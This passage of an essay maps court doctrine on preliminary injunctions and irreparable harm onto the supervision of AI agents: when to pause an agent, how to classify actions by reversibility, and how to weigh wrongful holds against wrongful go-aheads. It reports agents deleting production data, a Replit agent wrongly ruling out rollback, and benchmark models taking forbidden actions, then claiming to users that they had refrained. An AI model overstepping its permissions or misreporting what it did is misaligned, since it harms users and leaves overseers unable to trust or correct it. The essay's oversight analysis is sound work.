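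Automatic expiry prevents a temporary restriction from becoming permanent because nobody reviews it, but it needs a clear rule about what happens next, as the Texas case illustrates. Justice Alito had put the Fifth Circuit's stay on hold. In *United States v. Texas*, Alito (2024) extended his own order to 5 p.m. on 18 March, and on that day he extended it again with no end date. When the Supreme Court ended his order on 19 March, the Fifth Circuit's stay took effect and Texas could enforce the law, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Fifth Circuit then lifted its stay, and by 10:44 p.m. the law was on hold again, according to the law professor Vladeck.

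When a restraining order expires, the defendant is free to act. Letting an agent resume automatically after a pause expires may be reasonable if its next actions are reversible. But if it is waiting to delete a database, the end of the pause should cancel the deletion or send the decision to another reviewer.

A prompt hearing lets the other side correct the first account. In *Winter*, a White House council accepted the Navy's claim of an emergency within days, without notifying the plaintiffs. Ginsburg criticised this as a hasty decision on a "one-sided record". The trial judge heard from both sides and toured a destroyer before choosing the six restrictions. For an agent, the equivalent is a review by a named person with a deadline, who checks the logs and asks whoever assigned the task whether there is an innocent explanation. The agent's own account is not enough, because it can be wrong.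 In Lemkin's case, Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback.

Being able to modify an order later is useful, but it doesn't excuse a careless first decision. The appeals court in *Winter* had reassured the Navy that it could return for emergency relief if the restrictions left it unable to train enough forces. The Supreme Court called that assurance "cold comfort", because by then it might be too late. Bray suggests that judges ask the parties in advance for milestones that would show whether to end or extend an injunction. Similarly, a supervisor who pauses an agent could write down what evidence would justify releasing it, and could restore its read access first while still blocking deletions.

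## What makes a harm irreparable, and which agent actions cause one?

Since *Winter*, American federal courts have granted preliminary injunctions only to plaintiffs who show that irreparable harm is likely. Courts count much more ordinary harms than a death or the destruction of a painting as irreparable, including many that money could in principle put right. Engineers who build AI agents instead sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. The two tests overlap less than you might expect from their similar wording, and a supervisor who relies on only one will delay harmless actions and let damaging ones through.

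### What courts mean by irreparable

*Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of irreparable harm. Nothing can make up for some losses, such as unjust imprisonment or the loss of a child's companionship. Money could make up for others, but the person responsible doesn't have enough or keeps it where no court can reach it. In most cases, Lichtman says, money could make up for the loss, but a court can't work out how much it would take. He puts bankruptcy, restrictions on where someone may work and patent infringement in this last group.

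Lichtman even includes restrictions on speech. Courts routinely accept that money can't compensate for them, a view he calls ridiculous. An activist barred from demonstrating on a particular Sunday would often accept enough money to hold ten demonstrations the following week. But no judge can reliably say how much money would be enough to compensate the activist.

Lichtman gives two reasons why an early order is better than having a court guess the size of a loss. First, courts reject losses that look speculative, so their guesses tend to be too low. Second, even if high and low guesses balanced out, an award that is right on average would be wrong for particular people. Someone who expects to lose more than the average will spend too much on protecting themselves, and someone who expects to lose less will take too little care.

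In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, a lecture on commercial disputes, Sidak (2017) doubts that business losses are often too hard to measure for damages to be set. Economists now have far better data and statistical methods, he argues, and courts accept approximate figures for damages anyway. He also doubts that a harm is irreparable just because the wrongdoer lacks the money to pay damages, since the victim becomes a creditor and can end up owning part of the wrongdoer's company, as happened in a Californian trade-secret case after a billion-dollar verdict.

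Sidak offers another reading, in which a harm is irreparable when the act destroys value instead of moving it from one person to another. This distinction is helpful for agents. A mistaken payment moves money to the wrong account, but wiping the only copy of a research dataset leaves everyone worse off. His confidence about measuring harm is less helpful outside business, because econometrics can't put a convincing price on somebody's family photographs.

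### Likely and imminent

The harm must be imminent as well as likely, meaning that it would occur before the final judgment. If the trial will end in two years and the harm is five years away, the final judgment can prevent it and the plaintiff doesn't need an interim order. Lichtman describes interim relief as targeting harm that builds up during the case and is difficult to undo afterwards.

For an agent, the corresponding deadline is the end of the review. The harm from a transfer that a bank holds for a day usually isn't imminent in this sense, but the harm from PocketOS's nine-second deletion was. Whether a harm is imminent therefore depends on the oversight latency as well as the action, so an organisation that reviews actions faster will have fewer imminent harms.

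### Does the rule explain what courts do?

Courts apply an irreparable-harm test to final orders too. The leading case is *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange held a patent that covered eBay's "Buy It Now" function, and in 2003 a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The trial judge refused a permanent injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them commercially itself. The appeals court reversed, applying the general rule that a patent holder who wins its case gets an injunction unless the circumstances are exceptional.

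The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. It held that a winning plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public interest. Neither proven infringement nor a habit of licensing automatically decides whether a court should grant one. The justices still disagreed about how often courts should do so. Three stressed that courts had historically granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases, while four warned that companies living on licence fees could use the threat of an injunction to demand exorbitant sums. When the case went back, the trial judge again refused the injunction, because MercExchange's history of licensing showed that money was enough.

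The licensing point applies well beyond patents. An owner who has sold permission has shown roughly what it is worth, which makes the harm easier to value. A contract that fixes the compensation for an hour's outage could likewise make the harm from some of an agent's mistakes easier to value, at least between the parties who signed it.

*eBay* also cast doubt on the presumption of irreparable harm that courts had often applied when deciding on interim orders in trademark cases. A lawyer quoted in Managing IP's *US courts in “disarray” over irreparable harm* described the effect of *eBay* and *Winter* on those cases as profound. With the presumption in doubt, a plaintiff needs evidence of harm in the particular case. A company that labels every deletion irreversible makes a similar presumption about its agents' actions. This is a sensible default, but someone should be able to rebut it.

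The best-known critic of the rule is the legal scholar Douglas Laycock, who analysed hundreds of randomly selected cases in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991), focusing on what courts did rather than what they wrote. He concluded that judges still recite the rule, but that it no longer constrains their choice of remedy or explains which plaintiffs get injunctions at the end of a case. The Supreme Court has since moved the other way. In eleven cases over about fifteen years, it entrenched the requirement that ordinary legal remedies be inadequate, according to *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015). This suggests that Laycock declared the rule dead too early, though it doesn't refute his findings about the earlier cases.

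Laycock treats interim orders separately, and Lichtman explains why the stage of the case matters. When a court issues a permanent injunction, it treats its decision on the merits as correct, but at the interim stage it has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Brooks points out that judges are often unsure even after a trial, which weakens this contrast, but a legal system has to treat some decision as final.

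The same reasoning suggests that irreparability should matter to an agent's supervisor while the supervisor is still unsure whether the agent is doing anything wrong. Once a reviewer has established that an agent is making unauthorized payments, the company's ability to afford the refunds is not a good reason to let the agent continue.

### How engineers classify actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, a theory of agents that accept new instructions in the middle of a task, sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent:

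- **Idempotent** actions leave the world unchanged. Examples are reading a file and querying a database.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. In the paper's notation, exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, which means that doing *a* and then its inverse is equivalent to doing nothing. Creating a file and then deleting it is an example.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. An agent can send a correction after an email, or cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
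- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. The examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula in the paper's first definition, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), expresses only the usual computing sense of "idempotent", that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file satisfies the formula, because a second deletion changes nothing further, but the file is still gone. The class is safe because its actions must change nothing at all.

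Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. If nine of an agent's twelve tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75. They infer that if the user changed course, at least a quarter of the agent's actions could then be expected to cause a loss that better planning could not have avoided. But this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and it may use an irreversible one, such as a payment tool, only once in a thousand calls.

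A count of irreversible tools is a poor guide to how often an agent does something permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them (21.5%) irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of actual tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The two studies used different tools and definitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

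Waghmare and Sufi add a class between compensable and irreversible for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. They call an action fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action can already restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

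The PocketOS deletion met only the first of these conditions. Railway had copies of the data, but Crane couldn't restore them himself, and the loss soon affected his clients' customers. Calling the harm either reparable or irreparable would have been misleading, because the data could be recovered but the disruption that weekend couldn't be undone.

Even careful classifiers disagree about how hard a tool's actions are to undo. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools with suggestions from an AI model and approved 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the draft labels, while 67 rated the tool's actions as harder to undo than the draft had. One co-author's assisted review can't show which labels are right, but it shows how much they depend on assumptions, such as who is available to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed.

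The same action can also belong to different classes in different settings. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a half-written message in a plain text box came back when they reopened a closed tab in Chromium or Firefox, but not in Safari. In a box that allowed formatting, the unsaved text was lost in all three. A supervisor who sees only the call "close tab" can't tell whether the text will be recoverable.

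### The two vocabularies side by side

The table's second column is based on the technical classifications. The third is an inference that applies Lichtman's three kinds of harm to agents. The last lists typical conditions because actual times vary by service.

| Action | Can anyone technically undo it? | Would money repair the harm? | How long the chance to reverse it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit under version control | Usually, from the saved history | Yes; the loss is mostly the time spent on the repair | While the history survives and nobody has relied on the edit |
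| Deletion without a backup | No | Yes, if someone can recreate the data at a known cost; not for unique personal records | No time at all, unless the provider delays deletion |
| Payment | Before settlement; afterwards only if the recipient returns it | Yes, if somebody can pay | Until settlement |
| Sent email | No, but a correction can follow | Sometimes; damage to trust is hard to value | Seconds, if the mail service delays sending |
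| Disclosed secret | No, though the owner can replace a leaked password | Often not, because the loss is hard to value | Until someone reads or copies it; for a password, until someone uses it |
| Physical act | Sometimes; a robot can put a box back but can't unbreak a vase | Usually for property, not for death or serious injury | Until the movement does its damage |

The gap between irreversible actions and irreparable harms is widest for payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, as Zhai and colleagues do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is more precise and grades a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible and a released wire transfer as irreversible. A court would usually see a lost payment as the easiest harm to repair, because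 its size is known exactly. The loss becomes irreparable mainly when the recipient has vanished and nobody else can cover it, or when the payer goes bankrupt first. A mistaken $40 order therefore doesn't need a hold, even though it may be technically irreversible, but a transfer that empties a company's account probably does.

A deletion can likewise be irreversible without causing irreparable harm. If an agent deletes the only copy of a chart, nobody can restore the file, but an analyst may be able to redraw it in twenty minutes.

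Even the technical sources disagree about emails. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification similarly. Waghmare and Sufi put any content deliberately sent to outsiders in their irreversible class. The legal question of whether a correction would actually repair the harm is more useful here. A correction would repair the harm from a wrong meeting time, but it would do almost nothing if the agent had sent one patient's diagnosis to another.

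Harm can also remain after a perfect technical reversal. Suppose an agent publishes a company's unannounced results and removes the page five minutes later. The website is exactly as it was, but some investors have read the figures. Lichtman cites a dispute over a foster child, in which a temporary placement can strengthen the child's attachment to one family and so change the case. A judge can later revoke the placement, but the child will still have spent months with that family. *Task-State Governance* warns designers against creating an "illusion of complete reversibility", and its interface marks the effects that an undo command would not reverse.

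An irreversible action also isn't necessarily harmful. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that blocks an agent's action unless it can find an adequate way to undo it. The software uses five tiers of reversibility: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under certain conditions, compensation at a loss, the permanent use of something, and an effect outside the system. It scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero.

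In simulated customer service, the average score rose for four of six models on airline tasks but fell for five of the six on retail tasks. The actions the software blocked most often in the retail tasks included returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. On the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change helped one model about as much as the full system did. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the analysis of reversibility caused the gains.

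Reversibility seems more useful for deciding which actions to examine closely than for deciding which to refuse. The agent can usually proceed if someone available can undo the effect in time, or if money would repair it and somebody can pay. The case for holding an action is strongest when neither is true and the supervisor has real doubts about whether the action is authorized.

### Do models notice before they act?

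People assign these labels in advance, and no list will cover every tool and situation, so it would help a great deal if the model could itself detect when it was about to do something permanent. Researchers have studied indirectly whether models can do this, mostly by observing their behavior.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail, such as an instruction, a record or an available tool, so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action, but held back in only 59.1% of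 the cases where they should have.

About half the tasks involved changing something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. The stakes were higher for changes, so the models should have been more careful with them. Instead, they held back correctly slightly less often when a task involved a change (58.5%) than when it did not (61.8%). This is an imperfect test because not every change is irreversible, but it suggests that whether a mistake would have a lasting effect made little difference to how cautious the models were.

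Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, models took the action and then told the user that they had refrained. Liu and colleagues also looked at tasks in which the warning sign appeared only partway through. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the model carried on after receiving the warning in a tool's output.

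Newer models have only partly solved the problem. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) gives agents a puzzle in which they can read records and then travel back in time once to change events. Anything an agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. DeepSeek Flash rarely read that record, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were among the models that read it in between a quarter and three quarters of attempts. After reading it, these three almost always gave up the blocked change or predicted that it would fail, so they could work out the consequence but often did so too late to avoid it.

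Reminders helped most of the models. One sentence in the rules prevented between a third and a half of the trap readings, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The repeated reminder worked as well as notes explaining what each record would block. The puzzle is artificial, but if the result carries over to ordinary tools, a short warning attached to each risky tool call should work better than a general instruction at the start.

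OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements in more realistic settings. In simulated workplaces that OpenAI designed to invite mistakes, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of tests and Astra in none. Unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% with Sol to 6.8% with Astra. When OpenAI gave both models a policy listing when to ask for the user's approval, unauthorized transactions fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. The policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of tests without it and 4.5% with it.

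These figures count outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether Astra recognized which actions were permanent or had become more cautious overall. The difference matters for oversight because a generally cautious model will also ask about actions that anyone could undo. Astra's most frequent remaining failures, transactions and leaks, are among the hardest to undo.

Common benchmarks do little to encourage agents to recognize actions that could cause irreparable harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, finds that several prominent benchmarks count a payment, deletion or external message as correct if it completes the task, even if the information that justified it later turns out to be out of date. These benchmarks also give no credit for recording how to reverse the action.

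## How should a wrongful stop be weighed against a wrongful go-ahead?

A supervisor can mistakenly hold an agent's legitimate action, which delays useful work, or mistakenly allow a wrongful one, which may cause irreparable loss. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. For example, a supervisor who wanted never to allow a wrongful deletion would have to hold nearly every deletion.

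Judges deciding on interim orders risk the same two mistakes. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that they compare the expected harm from each, and in 1986 Judge Richard Posner turned the comparison into a formula. Critics have raised some good objections to the formula, but it is useful for overseeing agents because it shows which facts a supervisor needs before deciding whether to hold an action.

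### The Leubsdorf-Posner rule

Posner's formula comes from *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Hospital Products made surgical staplers, and American Hospital Supply was its exclusive American distributor. Their contract would renew automatically unless the distributor gave notice by 3 June 1985. On that day the distributor confirmed in writing that the contract was renewed. The next day the manufacturer announced that it would treat the contract as terminated, and it soon told the distributor's dealers the same. The distributor sued, and the trial judge ordered the manufacturer to respect the contract until the trial. The appeals court upheld the order, with one judge dissenting.

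Posner reasoned that a judge who must act on an incomplete record should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". Let P be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, meaning that the conduct is wrongful. If the judge refuses the order, that is a mistake with probability P, and it costs the plaintiff irreparable harm Hp. If the judge grants the order, that is a mistake with probability 1 − P, and it costs the defendant irreparable harm Hd. The judge should therefore stop the conduct only if

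*P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd*

Solving for P gives the break-even probability, above which stopping is the cheaper risk:

*P > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd)*

If wrongly stopping the conduct would do as much harm as wrongly allowing it, the judge should stop it when it is more likely than not to be wrongful. If wrongly allowing it would do nine times as much harm, the judge should stop it when the probability that it is wrongful exceeds 10%. Both harms include harm to third parties.

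Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, retells Leubsdorf's own example of a welfare claimant who seeks another $20 a month. The extra money would let him buy food in bulk, raising his purchasing power by $32 a month. Judgment is five months away, so the welfare agency has $100 at stake and the claimant has $160. Neither could recover a loss afterwards, because the claimant has no money and the law shields the agency from orders to make up missed payments. If the claimant has a 40% chance of winning, the expected cost is $64 for refusing the order (40% of $160) and $60 for granting it (60% of $100), so the judge should order the payments even though the claimant will probably lose.

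### Should a supervisor hold a deletion?

Suppose an agent is about to delete some data, and there is a 5% chance that the deletion is wrongful. A wrongful deletion would cost $200,000, and holding a legitimate one for review would cost $300 in delayed work. These figures are invented. The expected cost of allowing the deletion is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000. The expected cost of holding it is 95% of $300, or $285, so the supervisor should hold it.

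The break-even probability is 300 ÷ 200,300, or about 0.15%. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether the chance of a wrongful deletion is 3% or 8%, because both are far above 0.15%.

Most of the holds will still be unnecessary. In 100 such deletions, a supervisor who allowed them all would make 5 mistakes costing $1 million in total, and one who held them all would make 95 mistakes costing $28,500 in total. Lichtman describes this as a tradeoff between the number of errors and their severity. A judge who always sides with the likelier winner makes the fewest errors, while one who also weighs the harms makes more errors but, ideally, less serious ones. He thinks there is no general answer to which is better. Here, holding is fairly clearly better for a company that bears both costs itself, because the 95 delays together cost less than a sixth as much as one lost dataset.

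The formula leaves out something that matters a great deal for agents. It assumes that waiting will lead to the right answer, because the legal system treats the final judgment as correct. A hold on an agent's action leads only to a review, and the reviewer may approve the deletion anyway. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of wrongful actions, the hold is worthwhile only if

*c × P × loss > (1 − P) × cost of delay*

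The table uses the same 5% chance and $300 delay, with two sizes of loss and two reviewers. One reviewer catches every error, and the other catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that people caught in a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

| Loss if the deletion is wrongful | Errors the reviewer catches | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of delay | Hold? |
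|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 100% | $10,000 | $285 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 13.6% | $1,360 | $285 | Yes |
| $20,000 | 100% | $1,000 | $285 | Yes |
| $20,000 | 13.6% | $136 | $285 | No |

For the $20,000 deletion, the reviewer would have to catch at least 28.5% of errors to justify the hold. That threshold would be higher if the calculation included the reviewer's time and any legitimate deletions that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

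The last row means that paying someone to look at the deletion is a poor form of protection, not that the company should let it through without any. A better reviewer would help, and so would a recovery window like the one Railway extended after the PocketOS incident, because it reduces the loss.

### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Mullenix called Posner's project "an abomination in theory and practice", partly because small changes in the estimates reverse the result. In Leubsdorf's example, the claimant gets the order with a 40% or 39% chance of winning the case but not with a 38% chance, and no judge can measure a party's chances that finely. The size of the loss is just as easy to dispute. Mullenix doubts that $20 of groceries is worth $32 to the claimant. If it is worth only $20, he doesn't get the order, but if he values it at $35, he gets it even with a 38% chance. A plaintiff could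 therefore obtain an order by claiming a larger loss, and in the extreme case orders would go to the highest bidder.

The first judges to use the formula applied it imprecisely. In one takeover case, the judge called the plaintiff's chance of winning a "long shot" and gave no figure. In another case, the judge found a "moderate" risk of irreparable harm to the plaintiffs, roughly equal to the defendant's. Judge Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, complained that the majority never explained how to measure the probability or either harm. Mullenix concludes that judges were exercising the same discretion as before and making it look scientific.

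She also sees a contradiction in the rule. Courts often call a harm irreparable because they can't measure it, but the formula needs a measurement, and if the parties could supply one, money would be an adequate remedy. The objection is fair in many cases, but not in Leubsdorf's example, where both losses are measurable but neither side could collect.

The objection about small changes is less serious than it looks because the two mistakes have almost the same expected cost near the break-even point. A judge who chooses wrongly at 38% adds only $1.20 to the expected cost. The size of the gap between the expected costs also shows how far to trust an answer. The $200,000 deletion clearly warrants a hold even if the estimates are poor. For the $20,000 deletion with the weak reviewer, the break-even probability is about 10%, and a supervisor may not be able to tell a 5% chance from a 10% one.

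Mullenix also argues that probabilities work for dice and cards, where the same events recur, but not for lawsuits, because every lawsuit is different. This argument applies less to agents than to courts. A company whose agents delete thousands of files a week does have recurring events, and it can count how many deletions turned out to be wrongful. The count may be out of date once the company installs a new model, and an average over routine deletions is a poor guide to the unusual one that triggered an alert. Even so, the count is better evidence than a judge has about a single trial.

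Posner had anticipated some of this criticism. The Seventh Circuit described the formula as a summary of how the familiar factors relate to each other, not a new legal standard or a "quantitative straitjacket". In another case later that year, it added that a judge should apply the formula only after the plaintiff meets the usual threshold requirements, including some likelihood of winning. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning would ordinarily fail at that stage, however large the potential loss.

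Laycock's objection is harder to answer. In a passage that Bray quotes, Laycock calls the formula a helpful summary of what judges balance, but argues that its variables have no single value even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments with different probabilities. He would have judges think in qualitative terms, such as whether the case is strong or weak and whether the harm is severe or slight.

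Using an average to represent a range of losses can hide what the supervisor needs to know. Suppose nine in ten wrongful deletions cost $500, because somebody has a copy, and the tenth costs $195,500. The average loss is $20,000, as in the last row of the table. Now suppose the reviewer catches 10% of the cheap mistakes and half of the expensive ones, which look more alarming. The reviewer still catches only 14% of errors overall, but the hold prevents an expected loss of $491 per deletion, which is more than the $285 cost of delay. The averages are nearly the same as before, but holding the deletion is now better than allowing it.

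Averages also leave out attitudes to risk, as Mullenix points out. A large company can treat a 5% chance of losing $200,000 as a cost of $10,000. The same loss might force a small company to close, so it could reasonably hold actions that the formula would allow.

### Do wrongful gains count too?

Lichtman argues that the usual comparison counts the harm each mistake does to one party but leaves out the undeserved gain to the other. Suppose a company holds a patent on a chemical process and asks a court to stop a rival's research. If the court wrongly refuses, the patent holder is harmed, but the rival also gains months of research it had no right to do, and has less reason to develop an alternative that doesn't infringe. If the court wrongly grants the order, the rival is harmed, and the patent holder gains protection it didn't deserve, which may encourage others to sue over doubtful patents.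 Lichtman would count these gains when they are as hard to reverse as the harms.

Ben-Shahar (2007), in *Against Irreparable Benefits*, replies that courts already count these benefits. In his example, a patent holder earns $100 with an injunction and $40 without one, while its rival earns $25 if it may compete and nothing if it may not. Refusing the injunction harms the patent holder by $60, the same amount it would gain from an order. Counting the benefit as well would repeat the same comparison. He adds that gains are usually easier to measure than harms. A court can look up what a rival earned from actual sales, but it has to guess what the patent holder would have sold without the competition.

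Adding the gains at full weight would change the comparison. A wrongful refusal would count as $85, the patent holder's $60 harm plus the rival's $25 gain. A wrongful order would also count as $85, the rival's $25 harm plus the patent holder's $60 gain. Because the totals are equal, the judge would only ask who was more likely to win, which raises the break-even probability from 29% under the original rule to 50%. Lichtman does not insist on equal weights, and Petty (2007), in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, argues for giving gains less weight than harms. People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, and it is harder to establish that a gain exists.

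Ben-Shahar seems right about the arithmetic, but he accepts Lichtman's point that a mistaken decision can change how people behave in future. This matters when a company profits from its agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent sends advertisements to a million people who have opted out. The harm to each person is tiny, so a supervisor comparing harms might allow the messages. But if the company keeps the customers it wins, it has little reason to make its next agent respect opt-outs. Taking away the profit afterwards would remove the incentive to ignore them, provided somebody can work out which sales came from the messages.

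### How uncertainty shapes conduct beforehand

In the examples so far, the person making the decision bears or considers all the costs. But Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz point out in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (2005) that a defendant whose legal rights are uncertain enjoys the full benefit of its conduct, while discounting the harm to others by the chance that it won't have to pay for it.

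Suppose a project would earn a company $100 and cost its neighbour $150, and there is an even chance that a court will hold the company liable. The company expects to pay $75 in damages, so it goes ahead, although the project destroys $50 of value overall.

Brooks and Schwartz argue that a preliminary injunction can correct this by giving the decision to the plaintiff. If the neighbour obtains an order and later loses the case, it must reimburse the company for the cost of complying. If the neighbour loses, stopping the project costs it $100, while letting the project continue costs it $150 in uncompensated harm. If it wins, it loses nothing either way, because it either avoids the harm or receives damages for it. The neighbour will therefore stop the project whenever the harm exceeds the profit, whatever its chance of winning.

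Leubsdorf (2007), in *Preliminary Injunctions*, takes this to mean that courts would grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. He defends the older approach, in which judges weigh the merits and the irreparable injury to each side's rights. The incentive argument depends on payments fully repairing the harm. If the neighbour would lose its only copy of something valuable, or the company would go bankrupt during the delay, a later payment wouldn't repair the harm, and the probability of a mistake matters again.

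A company supervising its own agent has the same bias as the defendant. It bears the whole cost of a delay but may never have to pay for harm to outsiders, such as the rental customers in the PocketOS incident. If it entered only its own expected losses in the formula, it would hold too few actions. Under Brooks and Schwartz's logic, outsiders could order a hold and would pay for the delay if they were wrong. But outsiders rarely know what an agent is about to do, so it would be more practical to make the company count their losses in full.

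### What is the interim order for?

In a 2026 article, Bray proposes a broader replacement for the formula. He separates three functions of a preliminary injunction, because how much predicting the winner matters depends on which function the order serves.

**Preserving options** means preventing a party from destroying a remedy the court may want to use at the end of the case. Usually only an interim order can do this, and the judge mainly needs to understand what harm each choice would cause.

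**Previewing the decision** means showing the parties how the judge sees the case, which may persuade them to settle. This is useful only if the preview reliably predicts the final decision, and a judge can share some of the same information in other ways, such as a settlement conference.

**Accelerating the decision** means giving the plaintiff now what the judge expects to award later. This also requires a reliable prediction. Bray considers this use of injunctions unnecessary because a court can hold the trial earlier.

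Pausing an agent's deletion preserves an option, since the company can still delete the data tomorrow. Warning the agent's owner that a reviewer is likely to reject a request would preview the decision, and the owner might then withdraw the request. Cancelling the request because the reviewer expects to reject it later would accelerate the decision. If the reviewer is that confident, making the final decision at once would be simpler.

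When the aim is to preserve options, Bray has the judge consider three variables. The first is the harm from not issuing the order. The judge identifies the remedy that might disappear, estimates its value, and predicts how likely the court is to need it, considering the merits only in that last step. The second is the irreparable harm that the order would do to the defendant, the court and others if the defendant turned out to be in the right. These two variables correspond roughly to the two sides of the Leubsdorf-Posner formula.

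A bond or deposit can reduce the harm from either mistake. If the plaintiff posts a bond that would compensate the defendant for a mistaken order, the harm it covers is no longer irreparable. The defendant can sometimes post a "no-injunction bond" instead, which would compensate the plaintiff and let the conduct continue. An agent's operator could likewise deposit enough money to cover a disputed payment and let the agent proceed without a hold. This wouldn't work for disclosing a patient's diagnosis, because money couldn't restore the patient's privacy.

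The third variable is learning, which is missing from the formula because the formula describes a single decision. A judge can revisit an interim order, and Bray notes that new information can come from the case itself, as the parties exchange documents and develop their arguments, and from the outside world. When someone challenges a new regulation, each side may predict disaster if it loses, and the court would know more after seeing the regulation in operation. Bray therefore suggests that an injunction might protect only the plaintiff while the regulation applies to everyone else, or that the court might switch the injunction on and off at set intervals and monitor the results.

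A company could learn about its own rules this way by requiring half of its agents to get approval before editing files, then comparing the errors in the two groups. It should do so only where it can reverse the mistakes, because what it learns would not justify permanently losing a customer's data.

### The merits as a filter

Bray calls his requirement that a case raise a serious question a "negative filter". Once a case has passed it, the judge doesn't treat the strength of the case as a separate reason for or against the order. Bray quotes Judge Mosman, who explained why in a logging case. The parties agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged if there were no injunction, though they disagreed about the consequences. But Mosman wrote that when parties argue the merits at this stage, they are often mostly guessing about important facts.

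Lichtman takes nearly the opposite view. He considers the merits the most reliable factor, because judges have experience evaluating legal arguments and evidence, while irreparable harms are by definition hard to quantify. Either view could be right about an agent, depending on the action. A supervisor can easily recognize a command to delete a storage volume but may not know what the volume contains. If the agent's permissions plainly exclude deletions, the supervisor may know that the action is wrongful long before knowing how much harm it would do.

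A filter that requires a specific reason for suspicion, such as a deletion unrelated to the agent's task, does answer Mullenix's worry about inflated claims. Without it, if a delay costs $300 and the claimed loss is $200 million, the formula would support a hold even if the chance of a wrongful action were only two in a million. Almost any action would qualify if someone imagined a bad enough result.

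But the filter could also let through a catastrophic action that gave no warning. Courts accept that risk partly because an injunction restricts a person's freedom before anyone has proved a violation. A company restricting its own agent doesn't need the same justification, so it can require approval for every deletion of a live database, even one it has no reason to suspect. The filter suits unplanned stops better, as well as stops of an agent that belongs to someone else.

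### Why time limits help

Bray argues that judges should issue injunctions that expire more often, because an expiry date encourages the parties to produce evidence promptly. He also criticises the sharp distinction between a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, because the strength of the evidence varies continuously and doesn't jump on the fourteenth day. He decides against creating many new types of order, because each would have its own artificial boundary. Software can set a hold to any length, so a company doesn't need fixed types of hold.

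Eric Brooks puts even more weight on the chance to reconsider. He objects to weighing the parties' hardships at all, because it lets judges replace the law with "their own freelance efficiency analysis". He would have them weigh the merits against option value, the value of being able to choose again later. His view is closer to Bray's on learning than on the merits. His objection to weighing hardships has less force for AI agents, because a company that sets its own rules for deletions isn't overriding any law when it compares the harm from a delay with the harm from a loss.

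A short first stage can change the result for the $20,000 deletion. Suppose the $300 is the cost of waiting a full day, and a ten-minute hold costs $5. During those ten minutes, a quick check clears 80% of the legitimate deletions, and the rest wait the full day. The average cost of delaying a legitimate deletion falls from $300 to $64, which lowers the expected cost of holding from $285 to about $61. Even the reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors prevents an expected loss of $136, so the hold becomes worthwhile. This assumes that the quick check doesn't release wrongful deletions that the reviewer would have caught.

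Bray also advises judges to look for a good enough decision rather than try to prevent every possible harm during a case. They have to estimate the harm that each possible version of an injunction could do, and those estimates change as evidence arrives. A supervisor with seconds to act has even less chance of finding the ideal restriction. If a ten-minute hold on one deletion protects the data and lets the agent continue with other work, the supervisor can impose it immediately and consider a narrower restriction afterwards.

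## When is it enough to correct mistakes afterwards?

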